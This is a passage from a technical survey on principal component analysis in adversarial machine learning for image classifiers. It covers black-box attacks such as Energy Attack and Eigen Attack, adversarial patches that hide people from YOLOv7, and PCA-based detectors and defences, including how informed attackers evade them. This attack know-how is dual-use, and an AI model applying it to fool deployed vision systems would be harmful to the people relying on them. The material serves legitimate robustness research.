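| 401–1,241 | 5% | 8.2% | 0.56% | 1.4 | 0.23 |
| 1,242–6,351 | 4% | 34.7% | 3.4% | 1.2 | 0.07 |
| 6,352–150,528 | 1% | 55.1% | 95.8% | 0.28 | 0.002 |

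On both datasets, the last group has the largest share of the gradient, mainly because it contains so many components. Per component, a one-unit change has the largest effect in the second group. In *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, Mouton (2024) found a similar pattern in smaller networks trained on small images. The top components contributed very little to adversarial perturbations, and the middle ones contributed most individually. In the spanning attack's singular-vector test, the first 200 directions also seemed less useful than later ones.

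Per standard deviation, the first group has about four times the effect of the second on both datasets. This estimate treats the gradient as evenly spread within each group. In the first group, however, the variance is concentrated in the earliest components, while the gradient is probably larger along the later ones. The advantage of the leading components is therefore likely to be smaller than estimated, and finding out how much smaller would require measuring the gradient's share along each component.

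On CIFAR-10, the first 300 components contain less than half as much of the gradient as 300 random directions would. On ImageNet, the first 400 contain about seven times as much as 400 random directions would. Shamir and colleagues' results, which used an autoencoder instead of PCA, are also below the random baseline on CIFAR-10 and above it on ImageNet.

Image resolution may explain the difference. Most of the 150,528 components of a full-size photograph are very fine patterns that the network barely responds to, so the random baseline is easy to beat. A CIFAR-10 image has too few pixels to contain patterns as fine relative to its size. But the two datasets also contain different images and classes, and the networks tested on them differ. Training the same kind of network on the same photographs at several resolutions would show whether resolution matters.

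### How training changes the balance

The balance between leading and trailing components also changes during training. Li, Cheng and colleagues tracked two networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the leading components' share of the gradient was highest after the first pass through the training images and then declined. They suggest that networks learn large-scale features first and later learn small-scale ones that improve accuracy but make the networks easier to fool.

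Adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial images as well as or instead of ordinary ones, increases the leading components' share of the squared gradient. In a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the first 300 components had 4.0% of the squared gradient after ordinary training, which is below the random share. After TRADES, an adversarial training method, they had 41.6%, about four times the random share. On ImageNet, the first 400 components had between 1.1% and 2.1% in four ordinary networks and about 15% in two adversarially trained ones.

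These figures fit a conjecture in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt along low-variance directions. The change in direction only partly explains why the networks become harder to fool. The gradient also becomes shorter, and in the DenseNet its average length fell from 0.248 to 0.009.

Even adversarially robust networks assign a class to images that vary along many directions in which photographs hardly vary. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) estimated the dimension of "perceptual manifolds", the sets of images that a network recognises as a given class. It used the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which roughly counts how many principal components share the variance. More robust CIFAR-10 models had lower-dimensional manifolds, but even those of the most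 robust model had a ratio of about 250, compared with about 10 for natural images.

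## Is it better to take the components from gradients or from earlier perturbations?

In theory, components taken from gradients or earlier perturbations should work better than components of images, because they describe what a model responds to. In practice, the advantage depends on having enough gradients and a surrogate model that resembles the target. Researchers who built attacks this way compared their components with random directions, simple patterns or autoencoders, but not with the principal components of images.

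### What gradient components describe

PCA of images needs no model, because it only measures how images vary. PCA of gradients, which the section on dimensions introduced, instead finds the eigenvectors of

G = (1/M) Σⱼ gⱼgⱼᵀ

where gⱼ is a model's loss gradient at the j-th of M images, scaled to length 1. The first k eigenvectors span the subspace with the largest average squared gradient share for those M images. On the same images and the same model, k image components can at best equal it. In the earlier example with three components, the leading image component had a gradient share of 0.12. PCA of that single gradient would return the gradient's own direction, with a share of 1.

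The guarantee doesn't extend to new images or other models. M gradients span at most M dimensions, and their components fit those gradients better than they fit new ones. An attacker without access to the target must also compute the gradients on a surrogate model, where they may point in different directions from the target's. The same limits apply to PCA of finished perturbations, which reflect every step of an attack rather than one gradient.

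### Small squares cut from perturbations

In *Energy Attack*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2021) avoided the shortage of samples by cutting perturbations into small squares. They took the perturbations from an attack on a surrogate model and made each square a row of a matrix P. A colour square of 5 by 5 pixels has only 75 numbers, so even a few perturbations provide plenty of rows. They then computed the eigenvectors of PᵀP without centring the data.

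The attack keeps all the eigenvectors. For each query, it draws one with probability proportional to its eigenvalue, tiles it across a region of the image, and moves every pixel value there by the full budget, up or down according to the pattern's sign. It accepts the change if the target's loss rises. The components therefore determine only how often the attack tries each pattern, and don't restrict the perturbation to a subspace.

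The test used 1,000 ImageNet images, an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. Both surrogates were networks trained on CIFAR-10, one normally and one adversarially. The table compares each method's mean number of queries with that of Square Attack, which tries squares of a single colour and needs no surrogate. Every method in the table succeeded on at least 99.5% of images.

| Target | Square Attack | Energy Attack, ordinary surrogate | Energy Attack, adversarially trained surrogate |
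|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 24 | 18 | 13 |
| Inception-v3 | 207 | 201 | 91 |
| ResNet-18 | 34 | 26 | 20 |
| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | 125 | 225 | 125 |

Components from the ordinary surrogate were slightly better than plain squares on the three convolutional networks and much worse on the vision transformer. Components from the adversarially trained surrogate cut queries by 41% to 56% on the convolutional networks, where the median was a single query, and tied with Square Attack on the transformer. As the algorithm is written, the first query covers nearly the whole image with one repeated pattern, so one such pattern was enough for at least half the images on those networks.

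Li, Cheng and colleagues found that adversarial training moves a network's gradient towards the leading components of images. The better surrogate in Energy Attack may therefore have supplied patterns closer to those components. Shi and colleagues found that single-colour squares strongly resemble the perturbation components of some models. PCA over patches of ordinary photographs also yields smooth leading patterns, so it would have been a useful control.

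Shi and colleagues also compared components from six models at three patch sizes, using the leading third of each set. At 5 by 5 pixels, components from different models were similar. At larger sizes, the similarity fell to the level of random patterns. They concluded that local structure transfers better than the structure of a whole image.

The measure exaggerates this effect because it compares components in pairs. Two sets of k components that span the same subspace but differ by a rotation have a typical pairwise cosine of only 1/√k. That is 0.2 for the 25 leading components of 5 by 5 colour patches, and 0.036 for the 784 leading components at 28 by 28. Comparing whole subspaces would avoid this problem.

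### Components of trained adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a pattern that covers part of a scene, such as a printed square held in front of a person. Unlike a small perturbation, it can change the pixels it covers by any amount. In *Eigenpatches*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2023) trained 375 patches to hide people from YOLOv7, a program that finds objects in photographs. They made each patch one row of the data matrix, computed the principal components, and rebuilt all 375 patches from the leading components, using as few as 2 and as many as 256.

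They placed a patch on every person in the test photographs and measured detection by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the detector misses people or reports people who aren't there.

| Patch on each person | Detection score | Share of the trained patches' effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0% |
| Trained patch | 0.46 | 100% |
| Rebuilt from 2 components | 0.63 | 37% |
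| Rebuilt from 8 components | 0.58 | 56% |
| Rebuilt from 64 components | 0.57 | 59% |
| Rebuilt from 128 components | 0.55 | 67% |
| Rebuilt from 256 components | 0.51 | 81% |

Plain grey patches left the score at 0.74, so the effect came from the patterns rather than from covering people up. Patches rebuilt from 8 components kept more than half of the effect, but using 64 added almost nothing. Even with 256 components, out of at most 374, the rebuilt patches lost a fifth of the effect, although Bayer and colleagues had computed the components from those same patches.

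In another test, they computed the components from only two patches and used those components to rebuild all 375. The average score was 0.52, lower than with 64 components from the full set. Bayer and colleagues suggest that these reconstructions resembled one of the two original patches. PCA ranks components by how much the patches differ along them, which may not match the components' effect on the detector, so a near copy of one working patch can be more effective than a blend of many.

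*Traversing the Subspace of Adversarial Patches*, a 2024 follow-up by Bayer, Becker and colleagues, compared PCA with two autoencoders on the same 375 patches. The detection score was 0.96 without patches, 0.84 with grey ones and 0.57 with the trained ones. Patches rebuilt from 64 principal components lowered the score to 0.70, and those from the autoencoders to 0.73 and 0.72. On a stricter version of the score, the three methods were within 0.02 of each other.

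Bayer and colleagues found that PCA with 64 components did about as well as autoencoders that compressed each patch to two numbers. They conclude that the more complex methods have no advantage over PCA, but the test does not establish which method would do better with the same number of dimensions.

They also trained detectors on a larger dataset, CrowdHuman, with patches on a quarter of the people. When attacked with the 375 trained patches, a detector that had seen no patches scored 0.84, one trained with a single patch scored 0.93, and one trained with ten scored 0.95. Detectors trained on random combinations of principal components scored between 0.90 and 0.94, so sampling from the components did not clearly improve on reusing one patch.

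### The surrogate's Jacobian

In *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2020) found their directions from a single image. Their data matrix is the Jacobian J, which holds the derivatives of a surrogate's outputs with respect to the pixel values. The outputs are the m numbers in one of the surrogate's inner layers, called its representation of the image, rather than its class probabilities.

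The method assumes that the target's answer depends on the image only through this representation. The target's gradient is then Jᵀw, where w is an unknown vector of m numbers. If w has length 1 and is equally likely to point in any direction, the average of ggᵀ over all possible gradients g is

JᵀJ / m

The eigenvectors of this matrix are the right singular vectors of J, so the method is PCA over the gradients the target might have at this image. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the K vectors with the largest singular values are the most efficient choice for K queries.

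The attack subtracts a small multiple of the first vector from the image and keeps the change if the target's probability for the true class falls. Otherwise, it tries adding the vector. After trying all K vectors, it recomputes the Jacobian at the new image. A pattern that doesn't affect the surrogate's representation has a singular value of zero, so the surrogate gives no reason to try it, even if the target responds to it strongly.

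Zhou and colleagues used a ResNet-18 surrogate to attack a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and a surrogate trained on CIFAR-100 to attack a CIFAR-10 network. They report that the surrogate made the attack considerably more efficient. They claim an advantage over cosine waves, which need no surrogate, only when the surrogate and target networks are similar enough.

### Gradient components against an autoencoder

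Liu and colleagues (2026) tested gradient PCA most directly. They computed a DenseNet-121's gradients for 9,000 images and trained an autoencoder to compress and rebuild them. They also trained it on a second version of each gradient, weighted towards the pixels that mattered most to the network's decision. They then used an existing black-box attack to draw random codes, which the decoder turned into directions in pixel space.

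This worked well on 100 images per target. With HopSkipJumpAttack, which QEBA also extends, the median L2 length of the perturbations fell from 1.63 to 1.07 on an ImageNet vision transformer, and from 2.64 to 0.82 on a ResNet-50 that recognises bird species. The original attack needed about 10,000 queries to reduce the bird classifier's accuracy to 66%, while the new one needed fewer than 1,000.

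The choice of images used to compute the gradients mattered only moderately. Against a bird classifier trained from scratch, the median perturbation length was 1.81 for the original attack, about 0.6 with gradients from ImageNet images, and about 0.76 with gradients from face photographs.

As a control, Liu and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with approximate PCA of the gradients from the same 9,000 images, keeping 9,024 components. In their published curves, this attack performed about as well as the unmodified one and clearly worse than the one with the autoencoder, even when the autoencoder used only plain gradients.

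They attribute the gap to the linearity of PCA, which can't capture curved structure in the gradients. But the number of components is also a problem. If each image supplied one gradient, there were 9,000 gradients, which have at most 9,000 components with nonzero variance, so keeping 9,024 discards none of them. The attack then searches the whole span of the gradients, and PCA's ranking makes no difference unless the attack favours the leading components when it draws directions.

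That span has about 6% of the dimensions of an ImageNet input. By the formula from the QEBA analysis, a subspace of this size improves gradient estimates only if its gradient share exceeds 0.245, the value expected for a random subspace. The attack did no better than the unmodified version, which suggests that the share was close to 0.245 and that DenseNet gradients at other images contained little more of the target's gradient than random directions would.

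Besides being nonlinear, the autoencoder had the advantage of being convolutional. It learns local patterns from every position in every gradient, so it has far more examples than the 9,000 rows available to PCA. Energy Attack also shares information across positions, but it uses linear PCA, and its patterns transferred from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. Comparing the autoencoder with PCA over small squares of the gradients would show how much of the gap is due to linearity.

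### Directions from the target itself

In *CIVA*, Wang and colleagues had access to the target, a DreamerV3 agent. They let it run undisturbed and, for each of 600 frames, computed a PGD perturbation aimed at lowering the agent's prediction of its future reward. They stacked the perturbations into a matrix of 600 rows and 12,288 columns, computed its singular value decomposition without centring, and kept 32 directions.

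Across three tasks, only 28 to 40 directions accounted for 95% of the perturbations' total squared length. The frames of a simulated task look alike, so a few hundred perturbations can describe what the agent responds to. A varied collection of photographs would probably need more.

On the simulated walker, these directions cut the reward by 26%, while another method that adds one fixed pattern to every frame cut it by 23%, so most of the effect there didn't require 32 dimensions. In the video game Pong, the learned directions cut the average score by 86%, from 21 to 3, while the fixed pattern cut it by only 14%.

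It also matters which of the agent's outputs the gradients come from. When Wang and colleagues used gradients of the agent's prediction of its immediate reward, the walker's reward fell by 4.8%, compared with 6.9% for random directions. This version changed both the subspace and the goal of the attack at each frame, so the subspace may not explain the smaller drop.

They argue that PCA of the agent's observations would capture how frames vary in appearance but miss what affects the agent's forecast, though they didn't test this. The learned directions beat random ones, but that doesn't show they would also beat the principal components of the images.

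### What this implies for components of images

QEBA is still the closest to a direct comparison, and its gradient components did no better than smooth patterns that need no surrogate. Liu and colleagues compared their attack with one by Esmaeili and colleagues that exploits the structure of the image itself. The median L2 length of the perturbations was at most 1.49 for Liu's attack and 16.33 for Esmaeili's. This is not evidence against components computed from a whole dataset, because Esmaeili's attack splits a single image into a simple background and a sparse foreground and changes only the foreground.

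An attacker may need fewer photographs than gradients to find useful components. The spanning attack saved many queries with 1,000 photographs, whereas PCA of gradients from 9,000 images saved almost none for Liu and colleagues. The attacks and targets differed, but measurements by Li, Cheng and colleagues suggest a reason for the gap. On ImageNet, the gradient is spread over far more components than the variance of the images is, so an attacker probably needs a much larger sample of gradients to find the important directions. One could test this by running the same attack on the same target with equal numbers of photographs and surrogate gradients, and the same number of components from each.

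## Do principal components separate adversarial images from natural ones, and can they protect a classifier?

Principal components separate some adversarial images from natural ones, but an attacker can usually avoid detection by choosing a different perturbation. Relying on the leading components gives a classifier limited protection. Fooling it usually takes a larger perturbation, but it is somewhat less accurate on natural images. Adversarial training protected better in the one study that compared the two defenses.

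Results depend heavily on what the attacker knows. An unaware attacker targets the plain classifier, while an informed attacker also has access to the detector or the projection and includes it in the attack.

### The variance of trailing coefficients

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, reported that adversarial images put abnormal weight on trailing components. Their detector subtracts the mean image and divides the coefficient along each component by that component's standard deviation, a step known as whitening:

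cᵢ = vᵢ·(x − μ) / √λᵢ

Across many natural images, every cᵢ has variance 1, even along components where images hardly vary. For a single image, the detector computes the variance within a block of trailing coefficients. A natural image should give a value of roughly 1, and a much larger value suggests a perturbation.

A perturbation δ adds (vᵢ·δ)/√λᵢ to the i-th coefficient. If δ is unrelated to the image, the variance rises by about the average of (vᵢ·δ)²/λᵢ over the block. This average is the squared Mahalanobis length of the perturbation's trailing part divided by the number of coefficients. Even a tiny change therefore raises the variance a lot if it lies along components where images hardly vary.

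Hendrycks and Gimpel tested FGSM with a step of 10/255 and an iterated attack with steps of 1/255. The table gives the chance that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random natural one, which would be 50% for a useless detector. Tiny-ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with 64-by-64-pixel images.

| Dataset | Coefficients used | FGSM | Iterated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10,000 to 12,288 | 100% | 92.4% |
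| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 to 3,072 | 100% | 92.8% |
| MNIST | 700 to 784 | 100% | 100% |

They also tried to evade their own detector by adding a penalty that kept the variance within one standard deviation of its average for natural images. The search found no adversarial digits on MNIST and failed for 92% of the images on CIFAR-10. They concluded that evasion is difficult but warned that future attacks might bypass the detector completely.

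*Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (2022) returned to trailing components with a mathematical argument that the two kinds of image become easier to tell apart as λᵢ gets smaller. In its plots of 1,000 adversarial and natural images, the coefficients overlapped along the leading components but separated clearly along the trailing ones. The argument assumes that the perturbation is independent of the image and has some length along the trailing components. An informed attacker can avoid those components.

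### Blank borders in MNIST

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-examined this detector along with nine others. They made adversarial images with their own attack, which finds smaller perturbations than FGSM, and computed the average coefficient size along each component. On MNIST they confirmed the original finding that natural and adversarial digits looked the same along the leading components and very different along the trailing ones.

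The difference came from how MNIST was built. Each digit sits in the middle of a 28 by 28 grid, so the border pixels in natural images are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 components consist mainly of these pixels and hold less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. Ordinary attacks slightly brighten the border.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's block for MNIST has 85 coefficients, and 74 of them belong to these nearly empty components. Whitening divides each coefficient by its component's standard deviation, which is tiny for these 74, so every FGSM digit scored more than 10 billion standard deviations above the natural average. Checking for non-zero border pixels would catch the same images without PCA, and an attacker can pass either test by leaving the border unchanged.

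On CIFAR, which has no blank border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference. This conflicts with the 92.8% in the table, possibly because their perturbations were smaller. In a related CIFAR-10 experiment with the same step size, Hendrycks and Gimpel's iterated attack produced perturbations with an average L2 length of 0.43, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed only 0.169 against an undefended CIFAR network. The detector's variance rises with the square of the length, so the longer perturbations would raise it about 6.5 times as much.

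Carlini and Wagner also made adversarial images by changing only the leading components, and the detector missed them. The searches on MNIST and CIFAR-10 therefore failed because the search method was weak.

### Two other detectors

*Efficient detection of adversarial images* (2020) uses trailing components to test how close an image is to a class boundary. The detector computes the image's coefficients along the principal components of the CIFAR-10 training set, randomly changes some of the trailing ones, and rebuilds the image. These changes barely alter the picture, so a natural image should keep its label, but the label of an adversarial image just across a boundary may change. An attacker can counter this by pushing the image further across the boundary. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a confidence setting that does this, although higher confidence requires a larger perturbation.

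Xin Li and Fuxin Li applied PCA to the values inside a network's convolutional layers instead of to the pixels. Their detector is a chain of simple classifiers, one per layer, and accepts an image only if all of them do. They reported that the first classifier caught 80% of adversarial ImageNet images with no false alarms. Carlini and Wagner tested the detector on CIFAR with their stronger attack, which made no attempt to evade it. The first classifier caught 56% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 40% of natural ones, and the whole chain wrongly flagged 98% of natural images.

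### Removing components from a single image

Jere and colleagues' detector applies PCA to the rows of a single image, rebuilds the image from fewer and fewer components, and classifies each version. The (k, p) point consists of k, the number of components at which the original label is no longer the top prediction, and p, the label's probability around k components. If an adversarial label depends on fine detail, it should disappear after fewer components are removed than a natural label would.

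They tested Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG19 on ImageNet images, each against three attacks: DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner, and a method that changes a few pixels at a time. For each combination, they collected 100 adversarial images and 128 correctly classified natural ones, then trained a small classifier on the (k, p) points. The classifier was right 94.81% of the time on average for the network and attack it was trained on, and 93.36% across all combinations. Always answering "natural" would have been right 56% of the time.

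These figures are high for a detector that uses two numbers, but if it errs equally often on natural and adversarial images, it would still reject about one natural image in 20. It may also have to run the network up to 224 times per image. Jere and colleagues note that the method needs images with many rows, which rules out small ones.

In *PCA as a defense against some adversaries*, Gupte, Banburski and Poggio (2022) repeated the test on 500 ImageNet images with more attacks and found the original results "highly optimistic". They also turned the detector into a defence that returns the first new label to appear as components are removed. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18. The last column is for a simpler defence that returns the network's second choice on the full image.

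| Attack and setting | Natural and adversarial images told apart | Correct label recovered | Recovered by taking the second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.0% | 100% | 96.4% |
| DeepFool, 0.01 | 83.5% | 46.8% | 8.8% |
| PGD, 0.01 | 79.5% | 55.5% | 10.2% |
| PGD, 0.05 | 58.5% | 37.6% | 0.6% |
| FGSM, 0.03 | 69.5% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| FGSM, 0.1 | 64.0% | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| FGSM, 0.5 | 81.0% | 1.6% | 1.0% |

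The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works, so it usually stops just after the wrong class overtakes the right one. The right class is still in second place, and removing a little detail restores it. FGSM changes many class scores at once, so removing detail doesn't restore the right class as easily. The detector therefore seems to recognise images that are barely adversarial. The defence recovered 83.4% of labels after Carlini–Wagner attacks on a second network, VGG-11.

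Each attack was tested on only about 100 images, so differences of a few percentage points in the detection results could be due to chance. Neither team tested an attack designed to fool the detector itself, and Gupte and colleagues suspect that an attacker who knew about the detector could bypass it.

### Classifying from the leading components

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues removed the trailing components from the classifier's input in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*. They computed the principal components of the training images, replaced each image with its first k coefficients, and trained a new classifier on those. Every new image goes through the same projection, so the classifier can't respond to anything in the discarded components.

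The defence is meant to force attackers to use longer perturbations, not to make attacks hard to compute. An informed attacker can still take the gradient through the projection and get a perturbation inside the subspace. The table shows how much longer these perturbations have to be on MNIST, with 80 components for the linear support vector machine and 40 for a small fully connected network.

| Classifier and attack | Images fooled | Size needed without PCA | Size needed with PCA |
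|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, best possible L2 attack | 50% | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| Fully connected, one L2 gradient step | 60% | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Fully connected, Carlini–Wagner (L2) | 90% | 1.5 | 2.16 |
| Fully connected, FGSM (L-infinity) | 90% | 0.11 | 0.23 |

The linear classifier gained the most, by a factor of almost six, and its accuracy on natural digits fell from 91.5% to 90.6%. The fully connected network gained by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1, and its accuracy fell from 97.5% to 96.7%.

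Attackers unaware of the defence did much worse than informed ones. At an L2 length of 0.5, perturbations fooled the undefended linear classifier 99% of the time. Against the defended classifier, informed attackers succeeded on 19.75% of images and unaware attackers on only 2%. Testing the defence only against unaware attackers would therefore have underestimated an informed attacker's success rate about tenfold.

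Bhagoji and colleagues also tried a softer version called anti-whitening, which keeps every component but multiplies each coefficient by a power of that component's variance. The classifier can still use trailing components, but only with very large weights. With the coefficients multiplied by the variances themselves, a one-step L2 attack of length 1.5 fooled the fully connected network on 34% of images, compared with 39% for the 40-component version and 72% without a defence. Accuracy on natural digits was 97.3%, also slightly better than the 40-component version.

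### The retest on 26 models

Carlini and Wagner trained 26 fully connected networks on between 9 and 784 principal components of MNIST and attacked each one with full knowledge of the projection. The network with 25 components was the hardest to fool, and the perturbations that fooled it were nearly three times as long as those that fooled the network with all 784. This confirms that the defence helps a fully connected network.

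But almost any ordinary convolutional network was harder to fool than the best of the 26, and more accurate too, at 99.5%. A list of coefficients has no spatial layout, so a defender who projects images onto principal components has to give up convolutional networks.

One way around this is to project the image onto the leading components and then rebuild it as pixels. Carlini and Wagner trained convolutional networks on such images and reached 99% accuracy with 25 or more components, but the networks were no harder to fool than those trained on the original images. Bhagoji and colleagues had earlier found only a marginal improvement for a convolutional network, and suspected that PCA removes local information that the convolutional layers use.

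### Flattening the training images

Li, Cheng and colleagues, who found that little of a CIFAR-10 network's gradient lies in the leading components, used PCA only during training. They projected every training image onto the first 300 or 800 components. In a stronger version, they also filled the next ten components with random noise ten times as large as the natural variation there. The noise is unrelated to the class, so the network learns to ignore those components.

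The finished network classifies images without any extra processing step, so an ordinary white-box attack already takes the whole defense into account. The table gives results for a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 under the Carlini–Wagner attack, with the adversarial training method TRADES for comparison.

| Training | Error on natural images | Mean L2 length needed | Squared gradient in first 300 components |
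|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.9% | 0.090 | 4.0% |
| 800 components | 7.0% | 0.160 | 24.4% |
| 800 components and noise | 8.8% | 0.208 | 46.0% |
| 300 components | 11.7% | 0.256 | 71.3% |
| 300 components and noise | 16.5% | 0.308 | 94.2% |
| TRADES | 21.2% | 0.664 | 41.6% |

The strongest version made perturbations 3.4 times as long but nearly tripled the error rate. The mildest version made them 1.8 times as long and added about one error per 100 images. TRADES gave by far the best protection but also had the highest error rate.

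These are convolutional networks, so the gain seems to contradict Carlini and Wagner's retest, but the datasets may explain the difference. On CIFAR-10, 96% of the ordinary network's squared gradient lies outside the first 300 components, which leaves a lot for the method to remove. A convolutional network trained on digits may rely much less on fine detail, but neither paper measured this.

Moving the gradient into the leading components isn't enough to make a classifier robust. TRADES has less than half as much of its gradient there (last column) as the strongest PCA version, yet fooling it takes perturbations twice as long. Multiplying the average gradient length by the square root of that share gives a rough measure of sensitivity along the first 300 components. It is about 0.050 for ordinary training, 0.058 for 300 components with noise, and 0.006 for TRADES. The PCA method removes sensitivity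 to trailing components and leaves the rest roughly as it was, whereas adversarial training reduces both.

Li, Cheng and colleagues also combined their projection with a different loss function, MMC, and attacked the networks with PGD at an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Training | Accuracy on natural images | After 10 PGD steps | After 50 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMC | 92.5% | 25.6% | 9.2% |
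| MMC, 500 components | 90.3% | 42.5% | 24.9% |
| MMC, 300 components | 87.9% | 43.9% | 29.2% |
| MMC with adversarial training | 83.3% | 54.2% | 51.1% |

Against a ten-step attack, using 300 components seems to provide much of the benefit of adversarial training. When the attack runs for 50 steps, accuracy falls by another 15 percentage points for the PCA version and by only 3 for adversarial training. The ten-step attack therefore did not find the worst perturbations for the PCA version, and an attack longer than 50 steps might lower its accuracy further.

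### Does PCA help or hinder adversarial training?

Two studies on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, have different results. Both put a fixed PCA projection in the first layer of fully connected networks and let the attacker compute gradients through it.

*PCA improves the adversarial robustness of neural networks* (Al-Najjar and Megyeri, 2022) compared the PCA layer with a learned layer of the same size and with a random projection. After ordinary training, the networks with PCA resisted L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks better than those with either alternative. The comparison with random projection shows that reducing the number of dimensions doesn't bring the same benefit by itself. After adversarial training with an L-infinity budget of 0.1, PCA still helped against L1 and L2 attacks but made little difference against L-infinity attacks.

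Resistance to attack peaked at an intermediate number of components, most clearly on Fashion-MNIST. The numbers tested explain between 75% and 99.9% of the variance, which means 16 to 458 components for MNIST and 2 to 619 for Fashion-MNIST. With very few components, networks with no hidden layers lost accuracy on natural images, but deeper networks largely made up for the loss.

In *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025) found that adding a PCA layer to adversarially trained networks markedly reduced their accuracy on both natural and adversarial images. They used a network whose units switch on or off according to which side of a flat surface the image lies on, and widened its layers to make up for the smaller input after PCA.

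Rao and colleagues explain this by comparing distances. PCA finds the flat surface closest to the data, while adversarial training moves the network's switching surfaces away from the data so that a small perturbation can't push the data across them. The comparison is loose because the network projects images onto the PCA surface but uses the switching surfaces to separate them.

The difference in budgets may explain the disagreement better. Rao and colleagues trained with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, three times Al-Najjar and Megyeri's. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so a network that takes each pixel as a separate input can learn to ignore a change of 0.3 in each one. A principal component adds up the changes across the whole image before the network can ignore them. Running both experiments at several budgets would test this explanation.

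### Sparse components

The same reasoning favours components that use few pixels. Under an L-infinity budget ε, an attacker can shift the coefficient along a component v by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. For a component of length 1 with equal weights on all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, that sum is 28, so a budget of 0.1 allows a shift of 2.8. With equal weights on only 39 pixels, the sum is about 6.2 and the largest shift is about 0.62. Under an L2 budget, the largest shift along any component of length 1 is ε, however many pixels it uses.

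*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* tested sparse PCA, a variant that sets most of each component's weights to zero. On MNIST, about 5% of the weights remained. The classifier was a small fully connected network that took 100 to 200 components as input, and the attacker knew the projection. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.1, accuracy fell below 80% with ordinary PCA but stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. At 0.2, accuracy was close to chance with ordinary PCA and about 70% with sparse PCA.

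Sparse PCA also did better on a task with greyscale CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and frogs. Its advantage was larger under L-infinity budgets than under L2 budgets, as the calculation above suggests. The advantage was small against the black-box Square Attack.

The paper also derives an exact guarantee for a linear classifier on top of the projection. Let a be the combined weights that the projection and classifier give to the pixels, and m the margin between the two classes. No perturbation with an L-infinity norm below m/‖a‖₁ or an L2 norm below m/‖a‖₂ can change the predicted class. Sparse components can reduce ‖a‖₁, but this helps only if the margin doesn't shrink as much. The guarantee doesn't cover the nonlinear networks in the experiments. The paper compares the two kinds of PCA with each other but not with a convolutional network, the comparison that weakened the case for the original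 PCA defence.

### Guarantees from smoothing in a subspace

Randomized smoothing also gives guarantees for nonlinear networks. It classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a large enough majority, it is very likely to be the smoothed classifier's answer for every image within a computable L2 distance R. Al-Najjar and Megyeri describe work by Awasthi and colleagues (2020) that applies the noise in a low-dimensional space found by sparse PCA and extends the guarantee to L-infinity budgets.

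When the classifier projects the image onto k components and then adds noise to the coefficients, the guarantee covers every perturbation whose projection is shorter than R. A perturbation confined to the trailing components has no effect, however large it is, because the projection removes it. An attacker who knows about the projection therefore has to work inside the subspace, where a perturbation longer than R may still succeed.

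## Do perturbations built from principal components look natural?

Perturbations built from principal components do not necessarily look natural. Those built from leading components are smooth, like photographs, but can appear as blotches at commonly used perturbation sizes. Some of the least visible perturbations are made of fine grain, which is rare in photographs. Most of the evidence on visibility comes from related methods that use cosine waves, wavelets or generative models instead of PCA.

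### Four meanings of "natural"

Researchers who say that a perturbation fits the structure of natural images may mean any of four things:

- The perturbation is a combination of leading components.
- Its coefficients are of typical size, so its Mahalanobis length is small.
- The changed image stays near the data manifold.
- People do not notice the change.

None of the first three guarantees the fourth. A combination of leading components can be arbitrarily large, so it can ruin a photograph without any trailing components, for example by adding too much brightness.

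Keeping coefficients within their typical range limits the size of a perturbation, but not enough to make it hard to notice. In the ImageNet analysis by Alsallakh and colleagues, the first component explains about 24% of the variance. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, moving an image one standard deviation along this component changes a typical pixel value by 0.12, or 31 steps out of 255. Two photographs often differ this much in exposure, but the change is almost four times the common limit of 8/255, and anyone comparing the two versions would see it.

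A changed image can be close to the manifold of natural images and still differ visibly from the original. For example, replacing a photograph of one dog with a photograph of another gives a natural image, but the change is obvious.

Invisible changes can also fail the first three tests. For example, a checkerboard that moves every value in a CIFAR-10 image up or down by one step out of 255 has an L2 length of about 0.22. With the same pixel spread as before, components 801 to 3,072 have a typical standard deviation of about 0.02, so the checkerboard is about ten standard deviations long.

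In *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021) found a related effect without PCA. They used a network trained to recognise different crops and recolourings of the same photograph. Small perturbations aimed at a classifier also made this network worse at its task. Adding a second small perturbation that restored the network's performance often restored the classifier's correct answer too.

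Whether people notice a change also depends on whether they can see the original. A slightly brighter photograph is easy to pick out beside the original but looks ordinary on its own. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines imperceptibility for images shown alone. People rate how modified each image looks, and the average rating for adversarial images may differ from the average for the originals by at most a set tolerance, which was 0.2 in the paper's experiments. Adversarial images are compared with the originals rather than with an ideal photograph because many ImageNet pictures already have poor lighting and visible flaws.

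### What covariance leaves out

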